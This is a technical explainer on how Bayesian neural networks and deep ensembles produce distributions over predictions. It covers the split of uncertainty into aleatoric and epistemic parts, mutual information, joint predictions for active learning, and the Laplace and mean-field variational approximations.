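# Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles as distributions over predictions

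## Background: predicted probabilities, two kinds of uncertainty, and the posterior over weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of a single fixed value for each weight. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several ordinary networks with the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting points. An ordinary network gives one prediction per input, while a Bayesian neural network or a deep ensemble gives multiple predictions. Researchers usually read disagreement among these predictions as a sign that the model lacks the data or knowledge to settle the answer.

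A network trained to sort photographs into cats and dogs computes a score for each class. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. For a photograph x and a network with weights w, p(y|x,w) is the probability the network assigns to class y. Together, these probabilities are the network's predictive distribution for x.

Now suppose the output is (0.5, 0.5). The photograph may be so dark that nobody could do better than guess, in which case 50/50 is the right answer and another million dark photographs would not improve it. Or it may show a breed that never appeared in training and happen to fall near the border between the classes. More data would then help a great deal. The output is the same in both cases, so a user cannot tell from it which one applies.

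### Coins and Swahili

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Someone who speaks no Swahili might reasonably answer 50/50 when asked whether the coin will land heads or tails, and again when asked whether "kichwa" means head or tail. A dictionary would settle the second question (the word means head) but not the first.

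Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric. It comes from randomness in the outcome itself, so more data of the same kind does not remove it. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic, meaning that it concerns which predictive distribution is right, and more data or knowledge could reduce it. A person can therefore have no epistemic uncertainty and still be unable to predict the outcome. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, states that someone who knew the true p(y|x) exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty about x, even if that distribution spread its probability over several classes.

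The source of the uncertainty matters when a person can decline to answer or find out more. A hospital can refer a doubtful scan to a specialist, and a team with a limited budget for labelling data should spend it on cases like the word, where labels can reduce the uncertainty, rather than on cases like the coin. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the source may be irrelevant if the person must answer immediately, because an even-money bet on the coin is then worth as much as one on the word.

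The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the example suggests. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes that overlap when a learner sees only one feature of each object. In the region of overlap the uncertainty is aleatoric, and more examples will not remove it. Adding a second feature separates the classes and removes the aleatoric uncertainty, but it increases epistemic uncertainty because fitting a model in the larger space takes more data. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, accordingly treat the split as a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, are more critical, arguing that researchers use the two terms for more than two concepts and that different papers define epistemic uncertainty through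 densities, information or variances. The definitions above are adequate as long as what the learner observes and which models it can fit stay fixed.

Epistemic uncertainty has more than one source. A network's architecture might be unable to represent the true relation between inputs and outputs, whatever its weights. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call this model uncertainty, and they think it nearly vanishes for large neural networks, which can represent almost any function. Approximation uncertainty stays large, because the data do not single out the right function among all those the network could represent. A Bayesian neural network represents approximation uncertainty, but it does not protect against a change in the process that produces the data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that a careful estimate of a coin's bias is of little use if somebody may swap the coin between tosses.

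### Averaging over weights

The Bayesian treatment begins with a prior, p(w), a probability distribution over the weights that the modeller chooses before seeing any data. A common choice gives each weight its own bell curve centred on zero. The likelihood, p(D|w), is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the outputs in the training data D, given their inputs. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data:

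p(w|D) = p(D|w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator p(D) is the prior-weighted average of the likelihood over all possible weights. It makes the posterior sum to one.

As an example of how the formula works, suppose a network has only two possible weight settings, A and B, each with prior probability 1/2. Setting A gives the training labels a probability of 0.03, and setting B gives them 0.01. Then p(D) is 0.02, and the posterior probabilities are 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B. For a new photograph, setting A gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, and setting B gives it 0.1.

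Ordinary training picks A and reports 0.9. The usual training loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, and the usual penalty on large weights corresponds to a bell-curve prior, so training searches for the one weight setting with the highest posterior density. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, 2019) describes this as Bayesian inference with a very crude posterior that has all its probability at a single point.

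The Bayesian answer instead uses every setting:

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,w) p(w|D) dw

To predict the probability of output y, we multiply the probability that each possible setting of the weights gives to y by the posterior probability of that setting, then add up the results. This is the Bayesian model average, also called the posterior predictive distribution, and integrating over the weights is called marginalisation. In the toy case, the average is 3/4 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.1 = 0.7 for "cat".

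Wilson holds that marginalisation, rather than the prior or Bayes' rule, distinguishes a Bayesian approach. How much marginalisation changes a prediction depends on the posterior. If the data had favoured A by a thousand to one, the average would have been almost exactly 0.9, and the extra work would have been wasted. Wilson argues that this is rarely the case for neural networks, because a modern network has so many weights that many different settings fit the training set about equally well but disagree about new inputs.

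The Bayesian model average is itself a single probability vector, so it has the same problem as the dark photograph. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show this with the coin. Let α be the coin's probability of heads. One observer has no idea what α is and spreads belief evenly from 0 to 1, while another knows that the coin is fair. The average of α is 1/2 for both, so the average doesn't distinguish them. But if the coin landed heads three times in a row, the first observer's probability of heads would rise to 4/5, and the second's would stay at 1/2. To preserve this difference, we have to keep the spread of the predictions p(y|x,w) across the posterior as well as their average. That spread is a second-order distribution, meaning a distribution over predictive distributions.

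### Why nobody can compute the integral

The sum is quick to compute for two weight settings, but with a million weights and only two candidate values for each, the number of settings would have about 301,000 digits. Wilson mentions networks with 30 million weights. The constant p(D) requires a sum over the same settings, so even the posterior probability of one given network cannot be computed in practice. Drawing weights at random from the prior does not help, because almost every random network fits a large training set very poorly and contributes almost nothing to the sum.

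Samplers avoid computing p(D) because they need only the product p(D|w) p(w). Averaging the predictions of S weight settings drawn from the posterior approximates the integral. The shape of the posterior still makes sampling difficult. *Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026), which argues for using sampling in Bayesian deep learning, describes the posterior as complex and highly multimodal. A mode is a region of weight space where the posterior density has a local peak. A sampler that starts near one peak may take a very long time to reach another, because the settings in between fit the data badly.

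Many modes of the posterior are copies of one another, because exchanging two hidden units, together with all their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of 16 hidden units can be rearranged in about 21 trillion ways, so a typical mode has trillions of copies, and a sampler can miss them without changing the average prediction. Other modes correspond to functions that fit the training data but differ on new inputs. Missing these does change the average, and there is no general method for finding them all or confirming that a search has done so.

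### Yardsticks

Nobody can check an approximate average against the exact one for a large network, so much of the evidence comes from how well the predictions do on unseen data. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the model gives the correct class the highest probability. Accuracy doesn't depend on how high that probability is, so a correct prediction made with probability 0.51 counts the same as one made with 0.99.

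Log predictive density is the average, over unseen examples, of the logarithm of the probability given to the true output, and higher is better. Many papers reverse the sign and report it as negative log-likelihood. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 on the true class contributes about −0.11 and a probability of 0.01 contributes about −4.6, so one confident mistake lowers the total as much as about 44 confident successes. Log predictive density is also a proper scoring rule, which means that the expected score is highest when the reported probabilities equal the true ones. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) makes this property central to its method. If 70% of photographs of some kind show cats, reporting a probability of 0.7 for "cat" scores −0.61 on average, while reporting 0.9 scores −0.76.

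A classifier is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match long-run frequencies. Among the test inputs where it gives its top class a probability of 80%, about 80% of its answers should be correct. If only 65% are, it is overconfident at that level. Wilson reports that standard training typically makes image networks overconfident. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues stress that calibration is separate from accuracy. For example, on an even mix of cats and dogs, a classifier that always outputs (0.5, 0.5) is perfectly calibrated but can't tell them apart. Calibration is also an average over many inputs, so it can hide how reliable a particular prediction is. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that a patient wants to know how reliable her own test result is.

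The last yardstick, entropy, needs no true outputs at all. For a probability vector p it is

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

and its unit is the bit. A certain prediction has entropy 0, a 50/50 prediction has 1 bit, and an even spread over ten classes has 3.32 bits. In the toy case, A's prediction of 0.9 has an entropy of 0.47 bits and the model average of 0.7 has 0.88. Bickford Smith and colleagues give entropy a useful reading. It is the log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true output) that a forecaster should expect if the forecaster's own probabilities are right. Whether they are right is another question, and entropy cannot answer it. Nor can it separate the coin from the Swahili word, each of which comes out at exactly 1 bit.

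### Where the methods came from

Neural network ensembles came slightly earlier than practical Bayesian neural networks. Hansen and Salamon (1990) showed in *Neural Network Ensembles* that combining several similar networks reduces classification error, though they wanted to improve predictions, not measure uncertainty. MacKay (1992) showed how to put error bars on a network's weights and outputs in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*. A companion paper, *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks* (1992), argued that a classifier's output should come from marginalising over the posterior, and gave an approximation that takes little computation and moderates the outputs of the single most probable network.

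MacKay approximated the posterior with a Gaussian. Radford Neal instead sampled from the posterior using hybrid Monte Carlo, now known as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The test problem in Neal's *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics* was to predict the position of a simulated robot arm from 200 training examples, using a network with 16 hidden units and, by a count of its connections, 82 weights. One run needed 500,000 passes through the training data and took about four hours. The average of 250 sampled networks had a slightly lower test error than any conventionally trained network in the comparison, and the sampled networks disagreed more on inputs outside the region of the training data. Neal's thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1994), named two difficulties with the Bayesian approach. Integrating over the posterior takes a great deal of computation, and a prior over weights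 has no obvious relation to what anyone believes before seeing the data.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles largely to avoid such difficulties, writing that Bayesian neural networks were often harder to implement and slower to train than ordinary ones. They recommended training five ordinary networks and averaging their predictions, and presented this as a non-Bayesian alternative. Wilson disagrees that it is non-Bayesian. Each member of the ensemble sits at a different peak of the posterior, so in Wilson's view the ensemble approximates the Bayesian model average with several well-placed points, where ordinary training uses one. Sommer and Rügamer regard deep ensembles as a strong practical baseline, but a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases.

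## How a distribution over weights becomes a distribution over predictions

Deep ensembles and Bayesian neural networks obtain their weights differently but handle a new input in the same way. Each weight setting maps the input to a probability vector, and the method returns all of these vectors. Some decisions depend only on the average of the vectors, while others depend on their spread.

### From weights to points on the simplex

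For an input x and K possible classes, a network with weights w computes p(·|x,w), a vector of K probabilities. The set of all such vectors is the probability simplex. For two classes it is a line segment, because one number between 0 and 1 determines the vector. For three classes it is a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one class.

Now draw w at random from the posterior. The vector p(·|x,w) becomes a random point on the simplex, and the distribution of that point is the second-order distribution at x, written Q here. For any region R of the simplex,

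Q(R) = posterior probability that p(·|x,w) lies in R

Q is the pushforward of the posterior under the map from w to p(·|x,w). Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* that each weight setting yields exactly one predictive distribution, so all of the spread in Q comes from the posterior. In the earlier toy case with settings A and B, Q has 3/4 of its mass at A's prediction, (0.9, 0.1), and 1/4 at B's, (0.1, 0.9).

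The Bayesian model average is the mean of Q:

p̄(y) = E[p(y|x,w)]

where E stands for the average over the posterior. The mean is one point on the simplex, and very different second-order distributions can share it. Sale, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, define the mean and the uncertainty measures in terms of Q alone, without any weights. Their definitions therefore apply equally to networks that output a second-order distribution directly.

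Nobody can compute Q for a large network, so a Bayesian method draws M weight settings and runs the input through the network with each one. This gives M points on the simplex, each with weight 1/M. Equal weights are right for true posterior samples because a sampler visits more probable settings more often. A deep ensemble of M members also gives M points with weight 1/M, but the equal weights are an assumption, since ordinary training does not draw from the posterior. Wang and colleagues treat the two collections identically once they have the predictions, as do most measures of disagreement.

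### Different weights, same prediction

Q adds the probabilities of all weight settings that give the same vector. Suppose three settings have posterior probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the first two compute the same function, and the third gives a different vector. Q then has two points, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Five ensemble members that differ only in the order of their hidden units all make the same prediction, so the ensemble has no spread and takes five times the computation of one member.

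Besides reordering, splitting hidden units produces such duplicates. A common type of hidden unit, the ReLU, outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Two copies of a ReLU unit can replace the original if they split its outgoing weight in any proportion, such as 50/50 or 90/10. A network with more units than it needs therefore has a continuum of weight settings that compute the same function. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) analyses this redundancy. In its sampling runs on a regression task about concrete, changing the size of the network markedly changed the distributions of individual weights, while predictive performance stayed similar.

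Many weight settings lead to the same prediction, so uncertainty about the weights can be large even when the predictions agree. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues object to treating the entropy of the weights as epistemic uncertainty for this reason.

### Splitting the total

Researchers usually summarise Q with entropy. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the mean, H(p̄). Write p(y) for the probability that one randomly drawn member gives to class y. Since p̄(y) is the average of p(y),

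H(p̄) = −Σ p̄(y) log₂ p̄(y) = E[−Σ p(y) log₂ p̄(y)]

The average entropy of the members is E[H(p)] = E[−Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)]. Subtracting it from the total leaves

H(p̄) − E[H(p)] = E[Σ p(y) log₂ (p(y)/p̄(y))]

The sum inside the last bracket is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a member's prediction from the mean, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The total is therefore the average member entropy plus the members' average divergence from their mean. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2023) uses this split. The average member entropy is usually interpreted as aleatoric uncertainty and the average divergence as epistemic uncertainty.

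That divergence is also the mutual information between the label and the weights. If we pick a member at random and draw a label from its prediction, the mutual information is the average number of bits of information the label provides about which member we picked. It is zero if all members make the same prediction.

Mutual information can also be read in terms of losses. Suppose the posterior accurately describes which weights might be the true ones. A forecaster who reports the mean prediction p̄ then expects a log loss of H(p̄), while one who knew the true weights would expect E[H(p)]. The difference is the mutual information, which is therefore the extra loss expected from not knowing the weights. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, call this excess loss the regret and state that the correspondence is exact for a Bayesian model.

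Squared error gives a parallel split. Code "cat" as 1 and "dog" as 0, and let p be a member's probability for "cat". The variance of the label is p̄(1 − p̄), and

p̄(1 − p̄) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

The variance of the averaged prediction, p̄(1 − p̄), equals E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p), because E[p(1 − p)] = p̄ − E[p²] and E[p²] = p̄² + Var(p). E[p(1 − p)] is the average variance within members, and Var(p) is the variance between them. With more classes, Wang and colleagues sum this split over the classes. For two classes, their sum counts both classes, so every term is doubled.

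Four ensemble members are enough to see the splits at work. The table gives entropies in bits.

| Members' probabilities for "cat" | Mean | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information | Variance: total = within + between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 = 0.25 + 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 = 0 + 0.25 |
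| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.881 | 0.469 | 0.412 | 0.21 = 0.09 + 0.12 |

Four members that all answer 0.5 are like people asked about a fair coin, while members that answer 1, 0, 1 and 0 are like four people who are each sure what "kichwa" means but disagree. The total uncertainty is 1 bit in both cases, but it comes entirely from the members' individual uncertainty in the first and entirely from their disagreement in the second. Members that answer 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 reproduce the toy posterior, with three votes for A and one for B.

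The accuracy of the split depends on the members. Bickford Smith and colleagues warn that, with finite training data, the members' average entropy is only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data, and that the estimate can be far off. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) criticizes mutual information as a measure of conflict more than of ignorance.

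### Entropy or variance

Mutual information and variance usually rank inputs similarly by uncertainty, but they weigh disagreement differently. If two members give a class probabilities of 0.54 and 0.46, the between-member variance is 0.0016, the same as if they gave 0.99 and 0.91. The mutual information is 0.005 bits in the first case and 0.028 bits in the second. It is larger in the second because mutual information uses logarithms, which depend on the ratios between probabilities, and the members' probabilities for the other class, 0.01 and 0.09, differ by a factor of nine.

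*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) derives this weighting for large training sets. With n training examples, mutual information (in natural-log units) is approximately

(1/2n) Σ σ²(y) / p(y)

where σ²(y)/n is the variance of the predicted probability for class y and p(y) is that class's true probability. The formula implies that doubling the training set halves mutual information. It assumes that the posterior narrows to a bell curve around one weight setting, which is hard to square with the redundancy of large networks, so it is safer as a guide to what the measure responds to than as a forecast for any given network.

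Direct comparisons of the two measures often show only a small difference. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026), which covers Bayesian networks and ensembles, reports that mutual information and the standard deviation of the predictions rank test samples nearly identically. Kendall's τ, which equals 1 when two rankings match exactly, was between 0.86 and 0.98.

For numerical outputs, variance is the simpler choice. Suppose two members forecast tomorrow's temperature as bell curves centred on 18 and 22 degrees, each with variance 1. The variance within members is 1 and the variance between them is 4, so the total is 5. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) relates these variances to mutual information through ½ log(1 + between/within), which is a loose approximation when the members' predictions are close to bell curves with similar variances. Here it gives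 1.16 bits. The true mutual information must be lower, because it cannot exceed 1 bit with two members.

### What a handful of members can register

That ceiling holds for any number of members. The mean of M equally weighted predictions includes each member's prediction with weight 1/M, so p̄(y) is at least p(y)/M for every member. The ratio p(y)/p̄(y) is then at most M, so each member's divergence from the mean is at most log₂ M, as is the average divergence. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) identifies the average divergence as the mutual information between the prediction and the member's index, which is at most log₂ M bits because the index has M values. *Beyond Top-Class Agreement* (2023) gives the limit for two predictions as log 2, or 1 bit.

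An ensemble reaches the limit only when no class receives probability from more than one member, for instance when each member is certain of a different class. Five members can reach at most 2.32 bits. With 1,000 classes, a full second-order distribution could reach 9.97 bits, so five members would greatly understate extreme disagreement. With two classes, disagreement cannot exceed 1 bit, however many members the ensemble has.

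Small ensembles also understate moderate disagreement. Suppose Q has half its mass at 0.9 and half at 0.1, which gives a mutual information of 0.531 bits. Two independent draws from Q land on the same point half the time and then show no disagreement, so their average mutual information is only 0.27 bits. With four draws the average is 0.41 bits. The ensemble's mean is computed from its own members, so they lie closer to it than to the true mean. The expected variance of an ensemble with M members is exactly (M − 1)/M of the true variance, so five members recover 80% of it on average. Dividing by M − 1 instead of M when computing the variance removes this bias.

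Noise in the variance estimate changes which inputs rank as most uncertain, whereas a constant shortfall would not. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) models the scatter of members' scores as Gaussian and notes that three members leave the sample variance with only two degrees of freedom. Under that model, the standard error of the variance is as large as the variance with three members and 47% of it with ten.

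A small ensemble is enough for some applications. In a multiple-choice question-answering experiment in *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026), four models generally estimated epistemic uncertainty as well as ten. That result concerns one score per question, whereas choosing many inputs together requires much more of the ensemble members.

### Several inputs at once

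The second-order distribution at x describes only the prediction at x, not how that prediction varies together with predictions at other inputs, even though the same weights produce them all.

Suppose the four members give one photograph probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 for "cat". They give a near-duplicate the same probabilities in the same order, and an unrelated photograph 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Considered separately, the near-duplicate and the unrelated photograph have identical second-order distributions, with two points at 0.9 and two at 0.1. But if we learn that the original shows a cat, the probability of "cat" rises to 0.82 for the near-duplicate and stays at 0.5 for the unrelated photograph.

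A joint prediction keeps this information. It assigns a probability to every combination of labels for the inputs x₁ to x_τ:

p(y₁,…,y_τ | x₁,…,x_τ, D) = ∫ p(y₁|x₁,w) × … × p(y_τ|x_τ,w) p(w|D) dw

For one network with fixed weights, the labels are independent, so their probabilities multiply. Averaging over w makes the labels depend on each other, because each label is evidence about w. With τ = 1, the formula reduces to the Bayesian model average, which this literature calls the marginal prediction. In the example, the joint probability that both images are cats is 0.41 for the original and its near-duplicate, and 0.25 for the original and the unrelated photograph.

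*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with two coins. One is known to be fair, and the other has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The marginal prediction for a single toss is 50/50 for both. Over two tosses, the fair coin gives each of the four outcomes probability 1/4, while the trick coin gives two heads or two tails, each with probability 1/2. When the labels are repeated draws for one input, as here, the second-order distribution determines the joint prediction, and the covariance between two labels equals Var(p), the between-member variance. For labels at different inputs, the covariance equals that between their predicted probabilities, which no single-input distribution contains.

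This matters in active learning, where a learner chooses the examples that people should label next. A widely used rule, BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement), scores each candidate by the mutual information between its label and the weights. Its inventors meant it for choosing one example at a time, with retraining after each label. But as *BatchBALD* (2019) explains, applications usually take the b highest-scoring candidates at once, which amounts to adding up their scores. For the original photograph and its near-duplicate, the sum is 1.06 bits, but the mutual information between the weights and both labels together is only 0.74 bits. For the original and the unrelated photograph, both values are 1.06 bits. The summed scores are the same for the two pairs, so the learner may use its labelling budget on duplicates. *PowerEvaluationBALD* (2021) states that, in general, the sum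 is an upper bound on the joint value. The derivation in *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) shows that the gap, 0.32 bits here, measures how strongly the labels depend on each other.

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same problem with a service that can recommend two films to a user, who is equally likely to be either of two types. Film 1 almost surely pleases the first type and almost surely displeases the second, and film 2 does the reverse. Films 3 and 4 each please one type with probability 0.73 and the other with probability 0.5, which averages to 0.62. A service that judges each film separately picks films 3 and 4, and the user dislikes both about 13% of the time. Films 1 and 2 average only 0.5 each, but the user will almost certainly enjoy one of them.

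Drug discovery involves the same kind of hedging, because laboratories test compounds in batches. Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, searched a pool of 46,000 compounds for strong inhibitors of the protein EGFR. Their method needed a fifth as many rounds as a greedy search to find an equally potent best compound. A handful of ensemble members may not be enough for this, because they needed a number of sampled functions proportional to the square of the batch size to estimate the expected best result in a batch, and the sampling error shrinks only with the square root of that number.

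Ordinary test scores cannot reveal this shortcoming, because they evaluate one label at a time. Osband and colleagues built the Neural Testbed to measure it. A random neural network generates two-class problems with two input features, and each method trains on a sample. The score is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the method's predicted ones, for one label or for ten labels jointly, and lower is better. On single labels, an ordinary network scored 0.129 and a deep ensemble 0.128. On ten joint labels, they scored 1.367 and 1.356, so the ensemble was hardly better than one network. An ensemble whose members each include a random function that training does not change still scored 0.129 on single labels but improved to 1.015 on joint ones. Stochastic-gradient sampling, which approximates draws from the posterior, reached 0.947 on joint labels but required far more computation.

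These are small synthetic problems, so the result is better evidence of what marginal scores can miss than of how ensembles perform on photographs. Wen and colleagues also responded to an earlier claim that joint scores add little to marginal ones in practice. The disagreement is partly about which inputs the test uses. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021), a companion paper, notes that with high-dimensional inputs it may take a very large random sample before joint scores separate methods that marginal scores do not. Two random photographs are seldom related, so their labels are nearly independent. The paper therefore uses test inputs chosen to bring out the dependence. It reports that on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a small add-on network called the epinet gave better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks while using fewer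 parameters than two of them. The marginal predictions barely changed.

### Decisions that use the mean, and decisions that use the spread

Suppose somebody must act once, and the loss ℓ(a,y) depends only on the action a and the label y. The expected loss is

E[Σ p(y) ℓ(a,y)] = Σ p̄(y) ℓ(a,y)

and the spread has dropped out. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for any risk-neutral decision-maker, meaning one who cares only about the expected loss. Take a doctor for whom leaving a sick patient untreated costs 4 and treating a healthy one costs 1. The doctor should treat whenever the mean probability of illness exceeds 0.2. Four members at 0.5 and four members at 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 lead to the same treatment. The other members still matter, since a doctor who relied on one of those at 0.1 would send the patient home.

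Wen and colleagues extend this to decisions that depend on several labels. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, acting on an approximate joint prediction lowers expected reward by at most √(2d), where d is the expected KL divergence (in natural-log units) of that joint prediction from the exact one. The relevant prediction is the one for the labels that determine the reward. A good marginal prediction is enough for a decision that depends on one label, but Osband and colleagues prove that for some decisions that depend on several, a model with a small marginal loss can do no better than random guessing.

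A rule for declining to answer can use either the mean or the spread of the predictions, depending on its purpose. Paplhám and colleagues show that the best rule for limiting mistakes on the questions answered rejects the inputs with the highest total expected loss, whatever its source. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, add that the measure of total uncertainty should match the task's loss. For plain accuracy, that means rejecting inputs whose largest mean probability is low, so the mean is again enough. To refer cases where a better-informed predictor would do better, the rule should instead reject inputs with high regret, which the spread estimates. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best rule for limiting both mistakes and regret applies a threshold to a weighted sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, with at least as much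 weight on the epistemic part.

The spread can also guide spending on data. According to *JUCAL*, a team should label more examples if its total uncertainty is mostly epistemic, but may gain more by measuring additional features of each example if it is mostly aleatoric. Benchmarks support using the spread less clearly for choosing individual examples. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared scores for active learning on two tabular datasets and an image dataset, and total uncertainty did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty. They suggest that the problem may be the estimates of epistemic uncertainty, not the principle of using it to choose examples.

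The spread in predictions is most clearly useful for exploration, where an action can be worth taking for the information it provides. Wen and colleagues describe a gambler with K slot machines. All but one pay out half the time, and the last either always pays or never does, with equal probability. Every machine has the same mean payout, so a gambler who looks only at means has no reason to prefer any of them. But one pull of the last machine reveals whether it always pays, so the gambler knows whether to keep playing it or avoid it.

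## Methods that approximate the posterior

The methods differ in how they obtain weight settings. Some fit a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, and draw weights from it. Samplers simulate a path through weight space. Deep ensembles use the final weights from several training runs.

All of them work with the same function, the regularised training loss

L(w) = −log p(D|w) − log p(w)

Ordinary training minimises L, and the posterior is proportional to exp(−L(w)).

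### The Laplace approximation

This method starts from a trained network with weights w*. Near a minimum the gradient is zero, so the loss is approximately quadratic:

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L at w*. Taking exp(−L) turns the quadratic into a Gaussian with mean w* and covariance H⁻¹. The more sharply L curves at w*, the narrower the Gaussian. With one weight and a second derivative of 4, for example, the standard deviation is 1/2. The method assumes that the posterior is a single Gaussian centred on the solution training happened to find. Since the first step is ordinary training, anyone can apply the method to a network someone else has trained, as Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) stress in *Laplace Redux*.

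The Hessian of a network with 25 million weights has about 6 × 10¹⁴ entries, too many to compute in full. One can keep only its diagonal, approximate each layer's block by a Kronecker product of two small matrices, or apply the Laplace approximation only to the last layer and hold the other weights fixed. Daxberger and colleagues found that the diagonal version did significantly worse than the Kronecker one. They also found that applying the method to only the last layer usually worked better than applying it to all the weights of an already trained network, and took much less computation. They recommend using the last layer with Kronecker factors as the default.

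A further shortcut changes how the method should make predictions. Most implementations replace the Hessian of the likelihood with the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which leaves out the network's own second derivatives. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, show that this amounts to replacing the network with a linear approximation around w*:

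f_lin(x,w) = f(x,w*) + J(x)(w − w*)

Here f(x,w) stands for the class scores before the softmax and J(x) for their derivatives with respect to the weights. The Gaussian is then an approximate posterior for the linear model, so they argue that the linear model should make the predictions too. They illustrate this with a classifier that has only two weights, so 100,000 HMC samples can show the true posterior. That posterior is skewed, while the Gaussian is symmetric and puts mass in regions where the posterior has almost none. Weights drawn from those regions gave extremely wrong predictions when used in the original network, and the averaged predictions fitted the data poorly. With the same Gaussian, the linear model's predictions were close to those from HMC.

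Linearising also removes the need to sample weights. The scores for an input x have a Gaussian distribution with mean f(x,w*) and covariance J(x) H⁻¹ J(x)ᵀ, and passing it through the softmax gives the second-order distribution. With two classes, a score s with variance v gives an average probability of roughly

sigmoid(s / √(1 + πv/8))

where the sigmoid is the two-class softmax. If the trained network gives "cat" a score of 2.2, it reports 0.9. A variance of 4 lowers the averaged prediction to 0.80. The variance is large where the score depends on weights that the data have left loose.

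### Mean-field variational inference

Variational inference picks a family of distributions q(w) in advance and searches it for the member closest to the posterior, as measured by the KL divergence from q to the posterior. That divergence involves the unknown p(D), but the following identity gets round the problem:

log p(D) − KL(q ‖ posterior) = E_q[log p(D|w)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The right-hand side contains only computable quantities. It is called the evidence lower bound because a KL divergence is never negative, so the expression never exceeds log p(D). Since log p(D) does not depend on q, raising the bound lowers the divergence between q and the posterior. The first term is higher when weights drawn from q fit the data well on average, and the second lowers the bound as q moves away from the prior.

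In the mean-field version, q gives every weight its own independent Gaussian. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, showed how to train such a q with ordinary backpropagation. The network stores a mean μ and a spread parameter ρ for each weight, twice the usual number of parameters. At each training step the algorithm draws standard Gaussian noise ε, sets

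w = μ + log(1 + exp(ρ)) ε

and computes the loss with these weights. It then follows the gradient back to μ and ρ. The logarithm keeps the standard deviation positive. At test time each fresh draw of ε gives one prediction, so the method can deliver as many as the user is willing to pay for.

Independence is a serious restriction. Suppose the data determine the sum of two weights to within a standard deviation of 0.14 but leave their difference uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1.41. In the true posterior, the weights are strongly correlated and each has a standard deviation of 0.71. The best independent Gaussians under this divergence have standard deviations of only 0.14, because the divergence heavily penalises q for putting mass where the posterior has little. If the prediction for a new input equals the difference, its standard deviation is 0.20 instead of 1.41. The fit is poorest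 in the direction that the data left undetermined, where epistemic uncertainty should be largest.

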